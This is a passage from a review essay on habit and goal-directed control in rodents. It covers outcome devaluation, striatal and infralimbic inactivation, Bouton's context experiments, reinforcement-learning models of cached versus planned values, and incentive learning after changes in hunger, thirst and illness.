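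Manusky and colleagues' experiment is partly protected against this problem. The mice drank similar amounts before each test, and the same 45 minutes of drinking reduced pressing in the mice with limited training. A separate group of eight mice preferred the other flavor after drinking one of them, but they had drunk for 90 minutes. The researchers did not offer the trained mice both flavors after the test, which would have shown directly whether the overtrained mice now wanted the flavor they had drunk less than the other one.

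### Switching habits off in the brain

An overtrained rat that keeps pressing for a devalued pellet may no longer know what the lever produces, or it may know but not use that knowledge. Researchers can test which is true by disabling the parts of the brain that support habit.

In 2004 Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine destroyed the dorsolateral striatum, the outer part of the upper striatum, in rats before training them to press a lever for food. After the experimenters devalued the food, intact rats with the same training kept pressing, while rats with the lesions pressed less. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies*, a review of this and related work, concludes that animals with such lesions seem to remain goal-directed throughout training.

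The lesion shows that habit depends on this region, but not that an existing habit conceals anything. The damage came before training, so the rats may never have formed a habit. A better test disables the region after the habit has formed.

Manusky and colleagues did this in their mice by injecting the dorsolateral striatum with a virus that made its cells produce an artificial receptor, which quiets the cells when a particular drug reaches them. Control mice received the same drug but a virus without the receptor, so any side effect of the drug should have appeared in both groups. All the mice received the drug only after they had finished training, 30 minutes before each test.

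Overtrained control mice again ignored devaluation. Overtrained mice with the striatum quieted pressed less after drinking the flavor they had worked for (p = 0.0145). They also learned not to press when pressing delayed the drinks. Since the lever produced nothing during the devaluation test, they must have retained the knowledge that pressing brought that flavor even while their behavior showed no sign of it.

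Some of the control mice in the 39-mouse experiment were also among the 27 in the main comparison, so the two demonstrations of habit are not fully independent. The difference in the drug's effect between overtrained and briefly trained mice was only just significant on the researchers' devaluation index (p = 0.048), though the evidence for it was much stronger in the test that delayed the drinks.

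Étienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross had found something similar in rats in 2003, in a different brain region. They temporarily inactivated the infralimbic cortex, a small area near the front of the brain, in rats that had practiced far longer than they needed to learn the action. These rats again pressed less for a devalued food, whereas overtrained rats with the area intact did not. Barker, Torregrossa and Taylor (2013) note in *Bidirectional modulation of infralimbic dopamine D1 and D2 receptor activity* that infusing dopamine, a chemical messenger, into the same area can also restore flexibility.

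More recent work suggests that the infralimbic cortex matters at the moment of pressing. In *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding* (2018), Barker, Glen and colleagues trained mice on schedules that produce either habits or goal-directed actions. Activity in the infralimbic cortex reflected whether a press had produced a reward in goal-directed mice, but not in habitual mice. When the researchers used light to quiet the area just as habitual mice pressed, the mice again adjusted to a change in what pressing produced.

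In an experiment that Bouton reviews, Shipman and colleagues trained rats extensively on one response in one chamber. Toward the end, they alternated these sessions with sessions that trained a second response in a different chamber. Inactivating the infralimbic cortex reduced the well-practiced response and spared the newer one, while inactivating the prelimbic cortex had the opposite effect. But devaluation reduced both responses, so the well-practiced one was not a habit when tested. Bouton concludes that the infralimbic cortex may be important for any well-practiced behavior, whether or not it is a habit.

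### A new place restores goal-directed control

Bouton's group then tried to find out why Shipman's rats were still goal-directed after so much practice. The first response became a habit when they repeated the long training without the alternating sessions in the second chamber, and also when they introduced the second response only after training on the first had finished. Free pellets in the other chamber, delivered between the last training sessions, made the first response goal-directed again, even when the rats learned no second response. The rats had evidently formed a habit, and the unexpected food had reversed it.

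A change of place can have the same effect without any unexpected food. Steinfeld and Bouton gave rats a modest amount of lever training in one chamber, enough for a goal-directed action, and then much more training in a second chamber that looked, smelled and felt different. They paired the pellets with illness in both chambers so that the rats would have the aversion wherever they were tested. Rats with the aversion pressed as much as the controls in the second chamber but less than the controls in the first.

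That could have been because the rats remembered pressing for pellets in the first chamber before the habit formed. Steinfeld and Bouton therefore repeated the experiment with a third chamber, where the rats had never pressed. Pressing was still a habit in the second chamber but goal-directed in the third. The rats received no food for pressing in the third chamber, so they must have learned elsewhere that pressing brought pellets.

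Bouton compares this to extinction, which doesn't erase what the animal first learned, as shown by the response often returning in a new place. He argues that long practice similarly adds a link between a particular place and the response, and that this link suppresses the animal's knowledge of the outcome there but has less influence elsewhere. By contrast, a goal-directed action learned in one chamber remains goal-directed in others.

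This conflicts with Perez and Dickinson's account of overtraining. On Bouton's reading, the animal in their model loses its knowledge of the outcome as the habit grows, and he doesn't see how the model could explain the return of goal-directed control without significant changes. Perez and Dickinson could still be right about what causes habits to form, but the rats' behavior in the third chamber is hard to explain if they had lost that knowledge.

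The place matters less if the rat gets unexpected food. In one experiment, Bouton's group replaced the usual pellets with a different kind for a single session after long training. When they then devalued the original pellets, these rats pressed less, while rats without the surprise session kept pressing. In another, they devalued the pellets first and gave some rats an unexpected 30-minute meal of an unrelated food in the home cage just before the test. This also made the habit goal-directed. Bouton suggests that surprising food may act as a change of setting, or may make the animal pay attention again to what it is doing.

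These results support Watson and colleagues' suggestion that the meal in a satiety test can itself restore goal-directed control. That could help explain why Vandaele and colleagues' pellet-trained rats looked goal-directed after a meal but habitual after illness. It doesn't explain why their sucrose-trained rats ignored devaluation in both tests. A meal also did not restore goal-directed control in Manusky and colleagues' overtrained mice, perhaps because the mice had already drunk both flavors freely outside the lever sessions and were not surprised to get them again.

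## A simulated agent whose reward is changed after training

Manusky and colleagues' overtrained mice pressed as if they had forgotten what the lever produced, but they used that knowledge again when the researchers quieted the dorsolateral striatum. An agent with two ways of choosing would behave like this if practice changed which one it used. In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan simulated such an agent in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. It has a planner, a store of cached values and a rule for deciding which of the two to use. Researchers can read a simulated agent's stored numbers directly instead of inferring them from behavior, as they must with a rat, so they can change a reward after training and see which numbers change.

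### A planner and a cache

The simulated task simplifies the standard experiment. On each trial, the agent can press a lever or go to a food tray. If it presses the lever, a pellet drops into the tray, and the agent gets the pellet if it then goes to the tray. Any other order ends the trial without food.

The planner learns where each action leads and what each outcome is worth. To evaluate a press, it traces the steps from the press to the pellet in the tray to the pellet in the mouth, then uses the pellet's current value. The cache stores one number for each action in each situation. The number for pressing summarizes the reward that past presses led to, without recording whether it was a pellet or a sip of sugar water.

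Both controllers estimate the same quantity, the value Q of taking action a in situation s:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the chance that the action leads to situation s′, the sum covers every possible next situation, and "max" is the value of the best action available in s′. In a final situation, Q is the reward, R. The planner estimates T and R and calculates Q from them at each choice. The cache stores Q and, after each step, moves the stored value a little toward the highest value stored for the next situation.

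### Ten for a pellet, two for grooming

Suppose an agent can either press a lever for a pellet worth 10 or groom itself, which is worth 2. Every press produces a pellet, and the agent doesn't discount later rewards and always takes the option with the higher value. Its learning rate is 0.1, so each experience closes a tenth of the gap between the cached value and the value it experiences. After long training, the cached value of pressing is 10. The agent then eats some pellets away from the lever and falls ill, which resets the pellet's own value to 0.

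Back at the lever, a planner calculates that pressing leads to a pellet worth 0. Grooming is worth 2, so the planner grooms immediately and doesn't press again.

An agent that relies on cached values compares 10 with 2 and presses. A worthless pellet arrives, and the stored value moves a tenth of the way toward it:

10 + 0.1 × (0 − 10) = 9

The next press lowers the value to 8.1, and the one after that to 7.29. After n presses the value is 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 2.06 after 15 presses and 1.85 after 16. The agent prefers grooming only after the 16th press.

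The correction takes longer if there is another learned step between the press and the pellet. Suppose the pellet now drops into a tray and the agent has to walk over to get it. After training, the press and the walk both have a cached value of 10, and the agent updates them in the order in which they occur. On the first round, it updates the press while the walk still has its old value of 10, so the press doesn't change. The walk then falls to 9. On the second round, the press moves a tenth of the way from 10 to 9, which makes it 9.9, and the walk falls to 8.1. The third round takes the press to 9.72. After n rounds, the value of pressing is

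10 × 0.9ⁿ × (1 + n/9)

This is 2.15 after 28 rounds and 1.99 after 29.

| Worthless pellets so far | Cached value of pressing, pellet comes straight away | Cached value of pressing, with a walk to the tray |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| 5 | 5.90 | 9.19 |
| 10 | 3.49 | 7.36 |
| 16 | 1.85 (stops) | 5.15 |
| 29 | | 1.99 (stops) |

A second extra step would raise the count to 42, because the value of each step can't fall until the value of the next one does. The agent would stop pressing sooner if the pellet were disgusting rather than worthless. If the pellet's value fell to −10 and there was no walk, the agent would stop after five presses. The planner wouldn't press in any of these cases.

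### Why the extinction test leaves the cached value uncorrected

In an extinction test, the lever produces nothing. The agent expected 10 and got 0, so its cached value still falls, and after 16 presses it is again 1.85. But a control agent that never fell ill and still values pellets at 10 also gets 0 for each press, so its cached value falls along the same curve. The two agents press equally often, and an experimenter would conclude that the illness had no effect.

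The difference appears when the pellets come back. If the lever delivers pellets from the start, the control agent's cached value stays at 10, while the other agent's falls by a tenth with each pellet. Daw and colleagues explain that, in general, a cached value does not reflect even a known change in an outcome until the action produces that outcome again. Adams's rats had shown the same pattern in 1980.

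Two planners would already differ in their first choice. The one that fell ill would groom, while the control would press until it learned that the lever no longer worked.

### Why practice favors the cache

The extra step also slows the original training. When an untrained agent gets its first pellet, the value of the walk rises from 0 to 1, but the value of pressing stays at 0 because the agent updated it before the walk's value changed. After the second pellet, pressing is worth only 0.1. A planner with the same experience can use what it learned about the tray to evaluate the press. Cached values are therefore least reliable early in training, especially for actions far from the reward.

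Daw and colleagues based their rule for choosing between the controllers on this difference in reliability. In their simulation, each controller produces a spread of possible values for an action, and a wider spread means a more uncertain estimate. For each action, the agent uses the average from the controller with the narrower spread, and it is more likely to choose actions with higher averages. Uncertainty here means not knowing the true odds. If the agent has learned that a lever delivers a reward exactly half the time, it is certain about the lever's value, even though it can't predict the result of the next press.

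Both controllers start out equally uncertain, but the planner's uncertainty falls faster because it applies each experience to every relevant action. What happens later depends on two assumptions that Daw and colleagues make. The first is that the world may change, so old experience gradually loses weight and neither controller ever becomes completely certain. The second is that planning introduces errors. In a large task, a planner has to skip some branches, which the simulation represents as noise that builds up with every step of the search. Reading a cached number adds no such noise.

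Evaluating the press takes one more step of search than evaluating the trip to the tray. With enough practice, the noise in the planner's estimate for the press outweighs its more efficient use of experience, and the agent switches to the cached value. The planner's estimate for the trip to the tray remains more certain than the cached value throughout training. After long training, the simulated agent therefore pressed as often for a devalued pellet as for a valued one, but was less likely to go to the tray for the devalued one. Overtrained rats showed the same pattern in an experiment by Killcross and Coutureau, though the difference in tray visits was significant only when the analysis pooled the ordinary rats with two groups that had brain lesions.

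A rat that learns two actions for two foods stays goal-directed, and the simulation reproduces this too. The agent's experience is then spread over more situations and actions, so it has less recent evidence about each one. This degrades the cache's estimates more than the planner's, so the planner keeps control even of the lever press.

The explanation of overtraining depends heavily on the assumed noise in planning. Without that noise, the planner would keep its advantage and no habit would form. Daw and colleagues aimed to reproduce the overall pattern of results rather than fit the number of presses, and they had no independent measure of how noisy a rat's planning is. Their simulated lever also works on every trial, so the simulation can't be used to study the difference between ratio and interval schedules, which is central to Dickinson's account.

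The theory fits some later findings better. Daw and colleagues predicted that unexpected changes in a task would favor the planner, because such changes make relevant experience scarcer. Bouton's group later found that surprising food could make a habit goal-directed again. A new chamber might have the same effect, since a rat has no cached values for a place where it has never pressed. The theory also fits the lesion studies. If both controllers learn side by side, disabling one should leave the other able to take over, as happened in Manusky and colleagues' mice.

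On this account, a habit isn't irrational, because the agent is pursuing the same reward by whichever method it expects to be more accurate. But this rule can fail after devaluation, because illness in the home cage lowers the pellet's value without making the cached value of pressing any less certain. The agent therefore keeps using a cached value that is now wrong.

### Planning only part of the way

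An agent with a planner may not adjust at once. Daw and colleagues note that artificial agents commonly save computation by searching part of the way along a path and using a cached value for the rest. Suppose the agent in the example looks one step ahead, from the press to the tray, and then uses the cached value of walking to the tray. That value is still 10, so the agent presses, even though its model includes the fact that pellets are worthless. It will continue until the cached value of the walk falls below 2, which takes 16 pellets.

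Animals may do something similar. Daw and colleagues cite an experiment in which animals learned a new response to obtain a signal that had once predicted food, even though the food had lost its value. Because the response was new, it was not a habit. The animals seem to have relied on a cached value for the signal rather than thinking ahead to the food itself.

### Correcting cached values offline

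An agent can also use its model to correct its cached values before it has to choose, as in Dyna, a system the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. *Shaping Model-Free Reinforcement-Learning with Model-Based Pseudorewards* (Krueger and Griffiths, 2018) describes how a Dyna agent records the outcome and reward of each real action. The agent then picks past actions at random, uses its model to predict their results, and updates the cached values as if those results had really happened. When it chooses, it uses only the cached values.

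In the example, the agent has learned, while away from the lever, that pellets are worth 0. While it rests, it recalls a press, its model produces a worthless pellet, and the cached value of pressing falls from 10 to 9. After 16 imagined presses the value is 1.85, and the agent grooms the next time it sees the lever. If it also has to walk to a tray after pressing, it needs 29 imagined rounds, or 58 steps. The number would vary in Dyna, which picks which steps to imagine at random.

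An agent like this could pass the devaluation test without planning during the test. Hours earlier, it may have combined its knowledge of the lever and the pellet.

Gershman, Markman and Otto, in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (2014), looked for this kind of offline correction in students at the University of Texas. Their task raised the value of an option instead of lowering it. Participants first learned, without rewards, that picture A on a black screen led to a green screen and picture B led to a blue one. They then chose between A and B for money, with A paying 2 cents and B paying 1. In the next stage, participants started directly on the green or blue screen and learned that the best choice paid 2 cents on green and 25 cents on blue. Finally, they returned to the black screen and chose between A and B ten more times without seeing what they earned.

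Gershman and colleagues designed the task so that neither caching nor planning alone would predict a switch to B. Participants never chose B and received the large reward on the blue screen in the same trial, so ordinary caching couldn't connect the two. The last stage rewarded only the choice on the black screen, so a planner using the correct rules would still choose A. Dyna predicts a switch, because replaying B after learning the blue screen's rewards would raise B's cached value.

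The proportion choosing B rose from 12 percent to 56 percent. In a second group, which counted high-pitched tones while learning about the green and blue screens, it rose from 11 percent to only 41 percent. The researchers had expected the counting to leave less capacity for replay. The counting also made people worse at learning the rewards. They chose the better picture on the green and blue screens 70 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent in the first group.

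In a further experiment, the researchers increased the number of trials on the green and blue screens from 30 to 50. People who counted tones still learned the rewards less well than those who didn't, but they now switched to B just as much, which makes poorer learning a less likely explanation for the smaller switch. In another experiment, everyone counted tones, and some participants then sat quietly for three minutes listening to a piano piece by Prokofiev. They chose B 54 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for those who had no rest. They learned nothing new while resting, so the rest seems to have given them time to use what they already knew. The evidence for this effect is modest, since the difference was only just significant and the published test gives more degrees of freedom than its 106 participants would allow.

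The participants might instead have been planning by the wrong rules. The opening instructions had told them to consider where each choice on the black screen would lead, and some may have kept doing so in the last stage. The researchers therefore had some participants count tones during the final choices, which should have disrupted planning. In one version, they also told everyone that the later screens wouldn't affect their pay. People who counted tones chose B 48 percent of the time, and the others 46 percent. A Bayesian analysis favored no effect over an effect by about five to one.

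Gershman and colleagues don't claim that this rules out every theory in which the two systems compete. After seeing the 25-cent rewards, a participant might also have decided that B was now the better picture and remembered that decision. This correction would still come before the choice, but it wouldn't require repeated replay.

This explanation fits overtrained rats less well. In illness experiments, rats usually have many hours between falling ill and returning to the lever, compared with the students' three minutes. If they spent even a little of that time replaying presses with the pellet's new value, they should stop pressing. Many keep pressing, so either rats seldom replay the lever when they are away from it, or replay doesn't correct whatever keeps them pressing.

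Krueger and Griffiths propose a different way for a model to train a habit. Their agent uses the model to calculate a small bonus for each action that leads toward a better situation and a penalty for each one that leads toward a worse situation. It adds these to the real rewards from which the cached values learn. For a transition from s to s′, the addition is

F = γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the model's estimate of each situation's value and γ is the discount for later rewards. An earlier theorem guarantees that additions of this form don't change which behavior is best. Krueger and Griffiths suggest that guilt could play this role in someone who breaks a diet by eating pie. In their simulated maze, the method found the shortest path faster than Dyna, but it adjusts a habit only as the agent acts. The penalty comes from the agent's own model rather than from the pellet, so it could help to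 correct a habit even during an extinction test, which Dyna's rival, plain caching, can't do.

### Habits that store no value

A cached value is a prediction of reward, even if it is out of date. *Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) models habits that strengthen with repetition and involve no prediction of reward.

Suppose each action has a habit strength between 0 and 1. Whenever the agent performs an action, that action's strength moves a tenth of the way toward 1, and the strengths of the others move a tenth of the way toward 0. After long training, pressing has a strength close to 1 and grooming close to 0. If the pellet then becomes worthless and habit alone controls the agent, pressing will never weaken, because every press strengthens it. The cached value, by contrast, fell below 2 after 16 pellets.

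Something else has to make the agent groom, such as a planner that occasionally takes over. The habit can then change quickly. After seven rounds of grooming in a row, pressing has a strength of 0.48 and grooming 0.52, so the agent has a habit of grooming. A new reward can therefore change such a habit only by changing what the agent does for reasons other than habit.

The two theories make different predictions once the lever delivers worthless pellets. But if a rat then stops pressing, we still can't tell which theory is right, because the cached value of pressing may have fallen or the rat's planner may have taken over.

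Researchers can test the theories more directly by varying how often people perform an action separately from how much reward it brings. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* did this in two tasks. Participants formed stronger habits for actions they had chosen more often during training, as the value-free account predicts. These habits also had little relation to value-based measures of habit. This supports a role for repetition in people, but doesn't show that repetition explains every habit or that cached values play no part.

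A change in bodily need is a further test, because it alters the reward itself. In *The Effects of Motivation on Extensively Trained Behavior*, Niv, Dayan and Joel trained rats for 15 sessions with one lever and one reward on an interval schedule, a procedure known to produce habits. In one experiment, the rats were neither hungry nor thirsty while they learned to press for either sugar pellets or sugar solution. The researchers then made some of them thirsty and tested them without any reward. Thirst makes the solution more attractive but has little effect on the appeal of dry pellets, and in a separate test the thirsty rats drank more solution than before but ate no more pellets. Yet in the unrewarded test, thirst didn't change how much they pressed for either.

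In the other experiment, hungry rats learned to press for sugar solution, and the researchers then made seven of them thirsty instead while six stayed hungry. The thirsty rats pressed less, but both groups drank the same amount when the solution was free, so its value can't explain the difference. Niv and colleagues suggest that hunger had been part of the situation in which the rats learned to press, so the habit was weaker when thirst made the situation partly unfamiliar.

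These results fit both kinds of habit, since neither a cached number nor a bare link contains information about whether the reward is wet or dry. They also show that a habit can stay the same when the reward itself changes, not only when what the animal has learned about a food changes. The groups were small, though, so a modest effect of thirst could have gone unnoticed.

### A planner that keeps pressing

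Daw later helped develop an explanation of persistent pressing that involves no habit. Garrett and colleagues simulated an agent that always plans, but learns what each action leads to separately for each situation it infers. It infers the situation from its surroundings, whether a lever is present, where the trial starts, and what follows each action.

The agent is strongly biased toward explaining all its trials with a few situations. The chance that a new trial belongs to a known situation rises with the number of trials already assigned to it, and the chance of a new situation starts out tiny. The agent adds one only when it has strong evidence, such as a surprising outcome.

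Garrett and colleagues trained the agent to press a lever for pellets for either 30 or 60 trials. They then gave it 15 trials without the lever in which eating a pellet led to illness, while control agents had pellets and illness separately. After 30 training trials, the agent mostly assigned the illness to the same situation as the lever training, so it learned that pellets led to illness in that situation and pressed much less than the controls. After 60 trials, it had more evidence that pellets were good, so the illness was more surprising and the agent assigned more of the illness trials to a new situation. It therefore kept its belief about pellets in the lever situation and pressed about as often as the controls.

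In the worked example, this agent has two entries for the pellet, which is still worth 10 in the situation with the lever but worth 0 in the other. Each time the agent plans, it correctly predicts that pressing brings a pellet, looks up the value it believes applies, and presses. The pressing looks like a habit only because the experimenter assumes the agent regards both situations as the same.

The usual final check, a consumption test, doesn't reveal this. When Garrett and colleagues offered the simulated agents free pellets, agents that had fallen ill refused them after both short and long training. The test has no lever and starts with a pellet, so it resembles the illness trials more than the lever trials, and an agent can refuse a pellet but still press for one. The simulation also matches an experiment by Bouton's group, in which rats learned the aversion outside the lever chamber.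 The rats refused the pellets even in the lever chamber, but pressed the lever as much as the controls did.

Garrett and colleagues acknowledge that their model has more trouble explaining why a habit survives devaluation by satiety, because being full is itself a clue to the situation and should discourage pressing. They acknowledge that it also struggles when a habit survives a change in what pressing does. An agent that noticed the change might infer a new situation, but it would have no reason to think that pressing brought food there. Manusky and colleagues' overtrained mice kept pressing in both cases.

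Garrett and colleagues don't rule out habits, and they think it likely that the brain also uses simpler methods such as caching. Their explanation applies best to changes in what an agent believes an outcome will lead to. In their simulation, illness is worth −3 points and a good meal +1 in every situation. Only the agent's expectation about which of the two a pellet will lead to changes. If someone edited the rewards so that a good meal earned nothing, the agent's next plan would use the new value in every situation, however it had grouped its past experiences.

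## Why rats made thirsty must taste the outcome before they work for it

A simulated planner adjusts as soon as a reward changes because it looks up the reward every time it plans. Rats don't always adjust immediately, even when they are planning. In experiments published in 1988 and 1989 (reviewed by Dickinson and Balleine in 2002), Dickinson and Dawson changed rats' bodily needs after training. The rats' goal-directed actions did not adjust to the new state unless the rats had already tasted the reward in that state.

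Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one of which earned sugar water and the other food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them without rewards. Sugar water quenches thirst and dry pellets don't, so a rat that knew what each action produced should have worked harder at the one that brought sugar water. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) report in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* that the rats did so only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty. Without that experience, the type of reward made no difference.

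*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, an essay by Steven Byrnes on the neuroscience of motivation, describes early sessions in which rats occasionally received pellets and sugar water with no lever or chain present. Some rats were hungry during these sessions and others were thirsty. All of them later learned the two actions while hungry and took the test while thirsty, but only the rats that had been thirsty in the early sessions favored the action for sugar water, although the others had tasted it too.

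Dickinson and his colleagues use the term incentive learning for learning what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state. The idea goes back to Tolman, who argued in 1949 that animals must learn through direct contact what a reward is worth to them when they are hungry or thirsty.

### Raising and lowering a single need

A rat switched from hunger to thirst loses one need and gains another. In 1992 Balleine changed only how hungry his rats were. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets, then let some of them eat freely before the test. These rats pressed as often as rats that were still hungry, unless they had eaten the pellets when they were not hungry before training began. He also trained rats that were not hungry to press for a new food, then made them hungry. Hunger did not make them press faster unless they had eaten that food while hungry.

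Lopez and colleagues did the same with thirst, using 32 rats. For six days, the rats alternated between free access to water and 22.5 hours without it. On three of those days, each rat drank a flavored sugar or maltodextrin solution in a separate cage. Some rats always drank it when thirsty, and the others always drank it when not thirsty. All the rats therefore had the same experience of thirst and the same access to the solution, and differed only in whether they had drunk it while thirsty. They all then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for that solution. Before the test, half of them had unlimited water.

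The table gives each group's presses as a percentage of its presses in the last training session.

| State when first tasting the solution | State at the test | Presses with no reward | Presses once the solution returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% | 71% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% | 77% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% | 96% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% | 85% |

While the lever produced nothing, rats that were no longer thirsty and had never tasted the solution in that state pressed as much as they had in training. Once the lever delivered the solution again, they cut back about as much as the other rats that weren't thirsty. The solution had lost some of its appeal, but they had not taken this into account before tasting it again.

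Each group had only eight rats, and the group that adjusted pressed only a little less than the rats that were still thirsty. The statistical test compared that group with the other three combined, including the group at 107 percent. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a change in thirst had no effect without tasting than of how large the effect is with tasting.

Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, tested the opposite change. Their rats learned to press when they had plenty of water, and some then went without it. Thirst increased pressing only in rats that had drunk the solution while thirsty. These rats were already pressing somewhat faster at the end of training (6.2 presses a minute, compared with 4.2 for the thirsty rats without that experience), but the analysis adjusted for this difference. When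 the solution returned, both thirsty groups pressed much more than the rats that weren't thirsty.

Niv and colleagues list the same pattern for a change from thirst to hunger and for an unpleasant bodily state. Most of the studies they list come from Dickinson, Balleine and their collaborators, so replications by other laboratories are particularly valuable.

### A stored worth for each bodily state

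Cached values can't explain why tasting mattered. In the 1992 thirst experiment, the rats tasted the solution before they had pressed the lever. A cached value for pressing would have come from the presses, which every group made while thirsty, so drinking in another cage days earlier could not have changed it. The rats must have stored something about the solution and combined it with their knowledge that pressing produced it.

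A second experiment by Lopez and colleagues supports this. They gave 36 rats one solution on days when the rats were thirsty and another on days when they had plenty of water. The rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for one solution and pull a chain for the other. When tested after unlimited water, the rats cut back on the action that had earned the solution they had tasted when not thirsty. A general loss of activity can't explain such a selective drop.

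These rats were planning, but they weren't reading the value of the outcome directly from their bodily needs. Daw and colleagues' simulated planner calculates the value of an action from T, its knowledge of where actions lead, and R, the reward at the end. A rat seems to replace R with an estimate that depends on both the outcome, o, and the bodily state, m:

R̂(o, m)

The rat revises this estimate only when it consumes o while in state m.

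Suppose a hungry rat has learned that pressing a lever gives sugar water, that pulling a chain gives pellets, and that each food is worth 10. It becomes thirsty, and sugar water would now give it a reward of 15 and a pellet only 3. But the rat has never tried either while thirsty, so it uses its estimates from when it was hungry, values the lever and the chain at 10 each, and has no reason to prefer one. If it then tastes sugar water and pellets away from the lever and chain, it can store the new values. The next time it plans, it values the lever at 15 and the chain at 3, although it has not pressed or pulled anything since becoming thirsty. A rat relying on cached values would have to perform each action to correct its value, and the agent in the earlier worked example needed 16 presses to do so.

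Tasting a reward in a new state doesn't seem to replace the old estimate of its value. In the last training session, when the rats were thirsty, the two groups that had first drunk the solution when they weren't thirsty averaged 293 and 314 presses, and the two groups that had first drunk it while thirsty averaged 271 and 301. Drinking the solution when they weren't thirsty had not made it less attractive to the rats once they were thirsty, but rats with that experience pressed less in the test if they had drunk their fill of water. They seem to have stored a separate value for each state and used the one that matched their current state. Lopez and Paredes-Olay similarly describe the theory as saying that the rat learns what an action produces, and separately learns that a state such as thirst makes a particular outcome more rewarding.

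A rat that keeps pressing after its needs have changed may therefore be planning with an out-of-date estimate of the reward's value, rather than acting out of habit. An experimenter can let the rat consume the reward in its new state, away from the lever, and then test it again. Its pressing should change if it was planning and persist if it was acting out of habit. In *Motivational Control after Extended Instrumental Training*, only the briefly trained rats adjusted readily.

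Editing a reward function could have the same effect on a planner that has learned what each outcome is worth instead of reading the reward function directly. The planner will keep using its old estimates until something corrects them.

### Weak sugar water that needs no tasting

Shipley and Colwill appeared to contradict the theory in 1996. Byrnes recounts that when they ran a version of the experiment with hungry and thirsty rats, the rats adjusted at once, without having tasted the sugar water while thirsty. But Shipley and Colwill had used a weaker sugar solution than Dickinson and Dawson, and when Dickinson and Balleine tried a weaker solution, their rats adjusted at once too.

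Dickinson and Balleine suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water to a rat. Rats have drunk plain water when thirsty many times before an experiment begins, so they already know how good it is in that state. They could apply this knowledge to the weak solution but not to the strong one, which tastes too different.

The second result shows that the solution's strength matters, but not that its similarity to water is the reason. A better test would use rats that had never been thirsty and so had never learned what water is worth in that state. If similarity is the reason, these rats should need to taste even the weak solution before they work harder for it.

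The explanation also makes the theory harder to disprove. If a rat adjusts without tasting the reward in its new state, a defender of the theory can say that it must have tasted something similar. Researchers would need to decide in advance which foods are similar enough. The pellet experiments suggest that few are. Balleine's rats must have eaten ordinary chow both when hungry and when full, yet they still had to taste the pellets on a full stomach to learn what they were worth in that state.

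### The lever and the flap

In Balleine's 1992 experiments, the food tray was behind a hinged flap. After pressing the lever, a rat had to push the flap open to get the pellet, which gave Balleine a second action to measure.

The change in hunger immediately affected how much the rats wanted to reach the food, but not how much they worked at the lever. Rats that had trained hungry, and had never eaten the pellets when full, still pressed often when full but rarely opened the flap. Rats that had trained full and were tested hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Byrnes imagines a full rat that presses eagerly, sets off for the tray, loses interest as it gets close, and later notices the lever and starts again.

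The flap might have been special because it smelled of food, or because opening it was the last thing the rat did before eating. In 1995 Balleine, Garner, Gonzalez and Dickinson removed the flap to test this. A change in hunger then directly changed how much the rats pressed the lever, even though they had not tasted the food in the new state.

The researchers also trained hungry rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for pellets, with no flap. Some rats pressed a lever and then pulled a chain, and others did the reverse, so neither the smell of a flap nor something peculiar to the lever could explain a difference between the first and second actions. The researchers then let some of the rats fill up on ordinary chow. Dayan reports that the full rats performed the first action as often as hungry rats, but the second action much less often.

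In another comparison, rats ate a few pellets before the test, either when hungry or when full, with neither the lever nor the chain available. All were full during the test. Rats that had eaten the pellets when full now performed the first action less too, while those that had eaten them when hungry kept performing it. Tasting the pellets had no further effect on the second action.

Dayan calls the motivation behind the first action powerful but "dumb". It is powerful because it can depend on what the action will eventually produce, and dumb because a rat that hasn't tasted the food in its new state works hard for something it wouldn't want to eat.

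### Tasting again after illness

In 1991 Balleine and Dickinson tested whether a rat that fell ill after drinking sugar water knows that the drink is bad. If the drink becomes a signal for illness, a single bout of illness should be enough to reduce lever pressing. The other possibility was that illness leaves a hidden association, and the rat learns that the drink is now disgusting only when it tastes the drink again.

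Researchers trained thirsty rats in a single session to press a lever for sugar water, then injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill, either immediately or after a delay. Balleine and colleagues report that, in several such experiments, the illness reduced pressing in the extinction test only if the rats had drunk the sugar water again before the test.

Byrnes retells a similar experience that Dickinson had on holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit on the stalls, and he gagged when he tried to eat some. He had acquired an aversion without knowing it, and it didn't stop him from setting out. One man's recollection is weak evidence, but it resembles the behavior of the rats that pressed eagerly and then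 turned away from the tray.

In the second experiment of a 2005 study by Balleine and colleagues, 16 rats earned sugar water by performing two actions in sequence, and then all became ill. The next day, with the lever and chain removed, half the rats received 30 small servings of sugar water and the other half received plain water. In the extinction test, both groups performed the action closest to the reward at a similarly low rate, but only the rats that had tasted the sugar water again cut back on the earlier action.

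When the lever and chain produced sugar water again, both groups cut back on both actions to a similar degree. Their aversions were therefore about equally strong, so tasting had not simply made the aversion stronger. The groups had differed only in whether they used their aversion when choosing the earlier action.

Adams and Dickinson's 1981 result is consistent with this, even though their rats had no separate tasting session. The rats became ill over several rounds, so from the second round onward they were tasting a food that had already made them sick.

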